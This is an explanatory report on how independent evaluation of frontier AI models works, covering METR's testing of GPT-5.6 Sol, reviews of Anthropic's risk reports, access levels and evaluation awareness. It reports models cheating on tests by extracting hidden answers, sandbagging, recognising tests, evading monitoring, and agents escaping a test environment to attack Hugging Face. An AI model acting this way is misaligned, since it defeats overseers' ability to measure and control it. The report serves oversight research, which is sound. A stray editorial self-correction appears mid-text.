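# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models: what it requires and how governments and companies can build it

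## What independent evaluation is and who does it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the state of the art. An evaluation is a structured test or examination that measures what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. It is independent when the evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the results and reports them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources. An audit is broader and checks a company's systems, practices and claims against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. It may include evaluations of models.

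Companies do much of this testing themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which they test a model, fix problems, test it again and then decide whether to release it. Outsiders usually need an invitation to examine more than the public product, and the developer has a large say in when they test, what they test and what gets published.

### One evaluation, from question to report

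In June 2026 the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. The tests went badly, but how they went wrong is instructive.

METR started with the risk that the model could automate AI research entirely, which might push development beyond human control. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that evaluators should map how a capability could lead to harm before they design a test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the prompts should resemble what an inexperienced person would type.

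METR keeps a suite of software tasks and records how long people take to solve them. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its "50% time horizon". The estimate has no upper bound unless the model fails some tasks, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

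Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools and sometimes extra training. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. They also depend on the budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. When performance is still rising like this, a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up its own coding harness.

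Scoring is where the trouble began. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore had to decide what a cheating attempt was worth, and the answer swamped everything else:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
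|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

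OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR reports that this review changed no conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR also says the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

The measurement problem affects more than one model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had already cited an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The full title of METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement.

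Evaluators also use methods other than task suites. UK AISI uses automated question sets, red teaming (experts probing a model by hand for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards) and "uplift" studies, which compare people working with the model against people working with another tool, such as a search engine. It starts with automated checks, which take one to two weeks including the report. A surprising result leads to manual work, up to expert red teaming and uplift studies that can last several weeks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. That is enough time for a decent look at capabilities but probably too little for a study with human participants.

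### Where independence begins

A developer can test its own model, commission someone else to do it, or open the model to a third party, meaning an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. Developers have advantages as testers. OpenAI ran its own experiments on how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it maliciously. It asked outsiders to review the method, because few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat such work.

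These categories are not always clear-cut in practice. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a Claude-based agent to stage thousands of simulated conversations. They found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed their system instructions well, resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts.

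Each company chose its own methods and wrote its own report, and each report included results unfavorable to the company that wrote it. This met the bare definition of third-party testing. But each company was judging a competitor that was judging it in turn, and both have an interest in the public thinking well of frontier AI. Their access was also limited. They tested released models through a public interface with some filters relaxed, and Anthropic ran no tests that required the models' private reasoning. Neither company was obliged to repeat the exercise. It seems better described as peer review between rivals, which was useful but is not something the public can count on.

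The other case is the paid contractor. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its agreements with outside testers. The quoted terms call the tester a "Supplier", treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval before the tester publishes anything. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. A contractor on these terms may be completely free to choose its methods, but even if the science is good, this is commissioned testing because the contractor does not control its report.

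It is tempting to draw the line at payment, and I think — no: the METR cases count against it.

That sentence slipped into the first person. It should read: "METR's cases are evidence against using payment as the test of independence, although it is an appealing test."

METR takes no money from AI companies, but OpenAI had the right to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the one on Claude Opus 5.5. Payment gives an evaluator a reason to please the developer, and control over publication lets the developer decide what everyone else learns. Several well-known third-party evaluations were independent in method and interpretation but depended on the developer for publication.

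### Kinds of evaluator

Specialist research organisations, several of them non-profits, have studied particular risks in the most depth. METR measures how much AI agents can do unaided. SecureBio works on biological weapons and built a test of practical virology knowledge. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model deceives its developers or underperforms on purpose. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so a tester who saw only the answers would have missed what OpenAI reports about its reasoning. The reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

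Government institutes can draw on national-security knowledge that private groups lack. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI are voluntary.

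Consultancies are newer to this work. Anthropic is arranging model evaluations and adversarial testing with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Such firms can presumably supply more staff than a small non-profit can, but they make their money selling services to companies, and developers are likely customers. Academics are more distant from developers and are well placed to ask whether the tests measure anything meaningful. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that results grow less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents.

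### Why test from outside, and how far to trust the result

The oldest reason for independent evaluation is companies' incentives. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of other industries in which companies checked their own work. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details are rightly confidential and most need an expert to interpret them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar case from the company's perspective, arguing that outsiders can examine what the public cannot safely see and then publish their reasoning. Outsiders also find things that insiders miss, as CAISI did, and governments need their own knowledge to prepare.

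These evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. Before February 2025, UK AISI judged the science "too nascent" for evaluators to give confident assurance of safety. That still looks right, given that one set of test runs produced results of both 11 hours and 270 hours. A working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but aclean result shows only that these testers found nothing with the budget they had.

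### From pilots to contracts

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded the group that became METR, partly because, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral body should develop the tests. In early 2023 her team examined GPT-4 and Claude before release. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version. METR later said this work should not count as an audit of either model. It described the projects as informal pilots or research collaborations in which it had no right to disclose its findings and there was no formal expectation that the work would affect release.

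The arrangements became more formal in 2026, under pressure. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and METR helped investigate. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In October Anthropic embedded six METR employees as evaluators, giving them company hardware, office space and broad internal access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, while SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, still needs approval to publish.

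ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was much narrower than the company had promised. Evaluators now have written terms and, in some cases, a right to publish, but AI companies still choose who evaluates them.

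### The six parts of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the standing ability to run and repeat evaluations. It requires access, compute, tools, staff, money and authority, and a shortage of any one can waste the others.

Access covers the model and the information needed to interpret its behaviour, such as reasoning records and incident reports. Compute limits how thoroughly an evaluator can test a model, as the tenfold increase in UK AISI's token budget showed. Tools include task suites, harnesses and scoring software. UK AISI provides Inspect, its framework for writing and running tests, for free, so newcomers don't have to build everything themselves.

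Staff may be the tightest constraint at present. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The source of the money also matters. Donations fund most of METR's work, and it refuses payment from AI companies. However, those companies give it large quantities of free tokens, so part of its compute comes from the firms it examines.

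Authority is the right to start an evaluation, obtain the evidence it needs, publish the result and hold someone accountable for it. An evaluator with enough money can buy computers and, over time, attract staff, but it still needs the developer's agreement or a law to obtain an unreleased model or to ensure that the developer acts on its findings.

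## Deciding what an evaluation must establish

The claim an evaluation checks determines most of what the evaluator will need. If a developer says that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, the evaluator needs biologists, a version of the model that does not refuse, and a large token budget. If the developer says instead that its filters stop anyone who asks for such help, the evaluator needs people who are good at getting round filters and a way to find out where the filters are switched on. A commissioner who orders "a safety evaluation" before deciding which claim it should check will probably pay for the wrong tests.

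### Four different jobs

| Job | What the evaluator mainly needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a dangerous capability | The model without its safeguards, hard tasks, compute, subject experts | Abilities that better elicitation would bring out |
| Testing safeguards | The working safeguards and skilled attackers | Places where the company does not apply them |
| Reviewing a developer's risk report | The unredacted report, the evidence behind it, answers from staff | Whatever the company got wrong or left out |
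| Auditing the whole organisation | Governance records, training and security information, interviews, repeat visits | Deception by the company, and risks that nobody can measure yet |

A claim that a model cannot do something always depends on how much is spent trying to get the model to do it. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might make the model reliable on hour-long software tasks. This limited the claim to what the model could do at a reasonable price. The reviewers didn't think the possibility of such a setup made Opus 4 dangerous, since it would be impractical and sabotage would take far more than an hour's work.

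Testing safeguards can take very few people. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. Permission to attack the company's internal systems was harder to get than the staff to do it.

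Even an excellent test of a safeguard shows only how it performs on the traffic it covers. Anthropic first deployed classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover conversations with the company's contractors until April 2026. A red team could have spent those eleven months trying to beat the classifiers without discovering this gap, because finding it required asking which traffic went through them.

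That is a question about the organisation, and Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should work at that level. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. A company can also create risk with a model it never releases. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it has no plans to release, so a testing programme tied to product launches would not cover it. In its June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models at release.

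### How the industry divides the work

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Its report on third-party assessment mostly describes what those members do or have considered doing. It sorts assessments by what they contribute to a developer's own safety process, and the three functions it names are confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Assessors may re-run tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or check the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the decision. They seldom re-run every test and tend to pick those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Even for these, they may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Asking whether a test measures the right thing takes fewer resources and can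 weaken a claim more. A quiz on pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology and provide little evidence of the ability to build a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles.

A reviewer who follows the whole argument can catch a developer treating a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there is no problem. But the documents describe the safeguards as the company designed them, which may not be how they operate. A reviewer with only the design documents for Anthropic's classifiers would presumably have missed the contractor chats.

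In robustness work, assessors apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. This is closest to what most people would understand by independent evaluation. In supplementation, outsiders add specialist knowledge or staff to the developer's own testing. That can be very useful, particularly in classified fields, but it isn't a check on the developer. A company that lists "third-party assessments" in a release document should say which of these it used.

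The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from critical thresholds, with robustness work added as they get close. This seems a sensible way to ration scarce testers. But the evidence for how far a model is from a threshold will often come from the developer's own tests, and under the Forum's scheme the developer also decides when to bring in outsiders and how deep they go. The scheme does not cover compliance with regulation or broader auditing, including examination of the developer's organisation.

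### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to help outsiders decide how far to believe an audit they did not conduct. The scale describes how much the auditors saw and how much they accepted without checking.

At AAL-1, auditors can mainly assess the properties of a particular system, and they rely heavily on information from the company. This leaves doubt about anything the company misreported and about everything outside that system. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. They want the companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, examine risks across the company and rely less on its statements, though they still have to take some of them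 on trust.

Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would rely on fewer assumptions and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had materially deceived them. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues ask funders to pay for research and pilots to make them feasible. Auditors need more access at higher levels, which can include access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff.

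Even a correct finding with a high grade may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state explicit conditions for each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any condition stops holding. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing systems.

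A harder problem, which no assurance level addresses, is that the evidence being audited may reveal little about risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature (Cotra, 2026). Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. If Cotra is right, even a perfect AAL-4 audit could establish that a company had been entirely honest without establishing much about the risk its models pose.

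### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. They are the best available record of what happens when an outsider checks a developer's argument instead of running its own tests from scratch.

The pilot concerned sabotage, which Anthropic defined as autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including code backdoors, poisoned training data and a model copying itself out of the company. It argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low for three general reasons: the models were unreliable at complex work, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing it, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

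METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgment would rest on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down, so their absence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic at first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

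That exchange is a good argument for giving reviewers the right to ask follow-up questions. The other checks were weaker. To catch misstatements, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

METR gave separate marks for the reasoning behind each claim, the adequacy of the information, and its agreement with the claim. It also graded every objection as minor, significant or critical, where "critical" meant likely to affect the key conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant objections. The final version had nine minor and three significant objections, and no critical ones. One significant objection was that Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about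 it in writing, so the alignment tests could be less trustworthy than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model wasn't very capable.

The next two reviews were less reassuring. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). In March it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It had noticed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed, and suspected there was more. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer working before release would not have.

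In February, Anthropic rated the risk that models might automate research and development as very low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that rating and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take account of them, but reached the same verdict.

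By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that estimate on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was light. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

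Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

These positions are compatible because a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is able to do the damage, is disposed to do it, and gets past the people and systems watching it. Strong evidence against any one of these conditions is enough to call the risk low. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and gave much less weight to alignment training or safeguards. They could therefore accept the conclusion that the risk was low while rejecting much of the case that the models were well behaved.

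An agreement of this kind becomes less reliable as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If limited capability no longer provides reassurance, the company will need the evidence about alignment and monitoring that METR found lacking. A commissioner who records only "METR agreed that risk was low" leaves out METR's criticism of that evidence, which is the part of the review that matters most for the next model.

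The November review went deeper and returned to automated research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives, so the disagreement about it deserves more attention than the agreement that risk was low. Readers are poorly placed to settle that disagreement because, Mother Jones reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's accompanying study of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, saying it was proprietary and could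 help competitors.

### Catastrophic and everyday harm

All five reviews are about catastrophic risks. In the pilot, METR noted that Anthropic's sabotage report did not aim to cover politically biased content, or even help for novices making biological weapons. Mother Jones says a small circle of non-profits that mainly fear existential risk has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety". If the same circle supplies the auditors, a company could keep getting good reviews while its products give people false medical information or encourage them to hurt themselves.

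Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour that harms users or others, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Individual audits could specialise, as long as the field as a whole covered all four.

This answers the objection to the idea of auditing but not the objection to current practice. Somebody has to make sure that the field covers everything, and skills do not transfer easily from one area to another. A team investigating self-harm would want clinicians and records of real conversations over months, and would have no use for METR's software tasks. A public body that cares about these harms should name them in the commission, because specialists in loss of control are unlikely to investigate them unless asked.

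The two concerns overlap in one place, since auditors of either kind would benefit from a good record of what goes wrong in ordinary use. METR relied on weeks of uneventful public deployment in its March verdict on Opus 4.6, and in the pilot it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

### What to settle in writing before testing starts

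Most of the trouble in these cases came from matters that a commissioner can raise at the outset. The agreement should answer at least these questions:

1. What exactly is the claim, and which models, uses and dates does it cover? Anthropic's August report stopped at 15 July and included models that the public could not use. A commission that names only "the latest release" would exclude them.
2. Which job is the evaluator doing? If it is helping with the developer's own tests, nobody should later present the work as a check on them.
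3. What result would count against the claim? METR complained in the pilot that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical, so that a different result would have changed the conclusion.
4. What will the evaluator take on the company's word? METR's checklist is a good model. It asked, among other things, whether training had quietly reduced a relevant ability, whether the model had ever been seen underperforming on purpose, and whether METR could get performance comparable to the best seen inside the company.
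5. How will the evaluator test those answers? Follow-up questions and private interviews need time in the schedule and a promise that staff will be available.
6. What may the company redact, and what may the evaluator say about it? In the pilot METR judged the extent of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance with the public interest, and whether they affected its disagreements with the report. By November it could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.
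7. Will the evaluator give one verdict or two? It should state separately whether it believes the conclusion and whether the developer's evidence supports it.
8. When does the finding expire? The agreement should name the changes that would end its validity, such as a more capable model or the removal of a safeguard, and say who has to report them.

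## Getting access to models and information

Once a commissioner has settled which claim to check, the evaluator has to ask the developer for the means to check it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide those means into access to the model, information about it, and time. Each is worth negotiating separately, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of the others, and more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. Detailed documentation of the training data is little use to an evaluator who has only four days. However much the evaluator has read, some faults, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers, are very hard to find from the model's outputs alone.

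### What an evaluator can ask for

With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read outputs. Charnock and colleagues define this category broadly enough to include things the public never sees: checkpoints saved during training, a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, the model's raw reasoning text, and a switch that turns off the filters around the model. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals or some ability to change the model. The evaluator might fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data, or see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access adds the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and the gradients, which show how the output would change if the activations or the model's weights changed.

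People use labels such as "black-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues count the weights and architecture as part of white-box access, and put source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) includes requests for several things that Charnock and colleagues class as black-box. Anyone requesting access can avoid this confusion by listing the items they want.

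An evaluator might need four kinds of information: what went into the training data, how the developer has set the model up for use, how the developer's own tests went, and what safeguards exist. Anthropic now accepts in principle that outside evaluators should get this kind of information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), its conditions for outside evaluation include access to information about how it trained its models and how its safeguards work.

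Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only version, checkpoints, raw reasoning and filter switch | System prompt and tools; sensitive topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Find obvious dangers and weaknesses |
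| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds detailed internal test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Draw out more capability and attack safeguards more precisely |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards the evaluator's own objective, direct access to filters | Adds dataset contents, design of agent software, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Look for abilities that outputs do not show, and check the company's reported results |

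An access level describes what the evaluator received, and is separate from the assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to deploy depends on the result. Few evaluators get even the full AL1. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the AL1 minimum. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach", and they may be right about the engineering. But the precedents they cite for fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show that a company would offer the same on its current flagship. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3's white-box work on a closed model. METR's later employee-level access at Anthropic still excludes details of model architecture.

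### How thin access hides a danger

Suppose a model could give real help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the developer gives an evaluator an ordinary account and one week to find out. The evaluator could miss this capability in several ways.

The model may refuse a task, and a refusal scores zero, just as a lack of knowledge does. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model, gives an example. Anthropic compared successive training snapshots on about 200 tasks to find any on which a later snapshot did markedly worse, which might indicate deliberate underperformance. It found eight, three of which were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later snapshots often refused those three, while the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. An outside evaluator with only the standard version would have recorded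 low scores on all three and might have considered them reassuring.

Training may also have suppressed a skill without removing it. Prompting alone may never bring the skill out, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can. Charnock and colleagues therefore regard fine-tuning as a way to get a more reliable upper bound on capability. Fine-tuning access matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights, because an attacker could then bring out skills that an evaluator limited to prompting would miss.

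The evaluator may also be unable to see why the model failed. Raw reasoning text helps distinguish a model that does not know the answer from one that knows it and withholds it, but outside evaluators often get less than that. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, had access only to summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, and the GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions.

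The model tested before release may differ from the one released, because evaluators usually get a checkpoint that the developer may go on training. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model's help from system cards and evaluators' reports, reports that SecureBio's biological tests of GPT-5.5 covered two pre-release checkpoints over eight days in April 2026. Longer testing windows can make this problem worse because the model has more time to change. A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat a small part of it on the final version. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the released model.

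Finally, evaluators need enough time with a model. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed, so they use the tests they already have. In miclchen's list, METR had seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and then three working days with Opus 4.6. The longest recent window was for GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release. The list omits models whose developers disclosed no dates, so these windows may not be typical.

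Limited access can also cause false alarms, because a hurried evaluator has no time to check whether an alarming result was a fluke. But most of these faults make the model wrongly appear safe.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness can distort results even when an evaluator has the right model and plenty of time. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also behave worse because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

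Models are good at recognising tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked questions about which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. The method needs only an ordinary interface, but it does not measure whether a model would suspect a test unprompted or act on that suspicion.

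Apollo Research addressed that further step in an argument published in May 2026 with the auditing group AVERI. The argument relies on two kinds of experiment that require more than black-box access. In one, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages that described the situation as a possible test raised the model's rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the other, Anthropic examined the internals of its own models. It found written signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs, in the activations, 6.5% of the time.

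Apollo concludes from this that evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects black-box results. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools, and intermediate activations. If a developer can suppress awareness inside its model during testing, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the equivalent. More generally, it wants outsiders to get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

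The parity rule is the strongest part of the proposal, because a developer that has already built a tool for its own staff cannot easily call it impractical. The evidence does not fully support the blanket assumption. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In one *SayDo* episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

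The results of Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.6 are also ambiguous. The company recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one of which indicated a test, and subtracted one set from the other to get directions that represent "this is a test". Suppressing one of these directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, while suppressing the others had much less effect. Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same in real use.

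Still, an evaluator with black-box access cannot tell which of these accounts applies to the model it is testing. This argument is narrower than Apollo's and better. It also matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being detected.

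Good behaviour in tests is therefore getting harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in OpenAI's models but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. METR (2026) found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it, which METR considers impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

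### The British case study

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of how far an evaluator can get without seeing a model's internals. The researchers tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an early, pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as generating training data or choosing a monitor. A second AI model simulated the user and the tool results. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the model was working on its own replacement, and whether a user was present.

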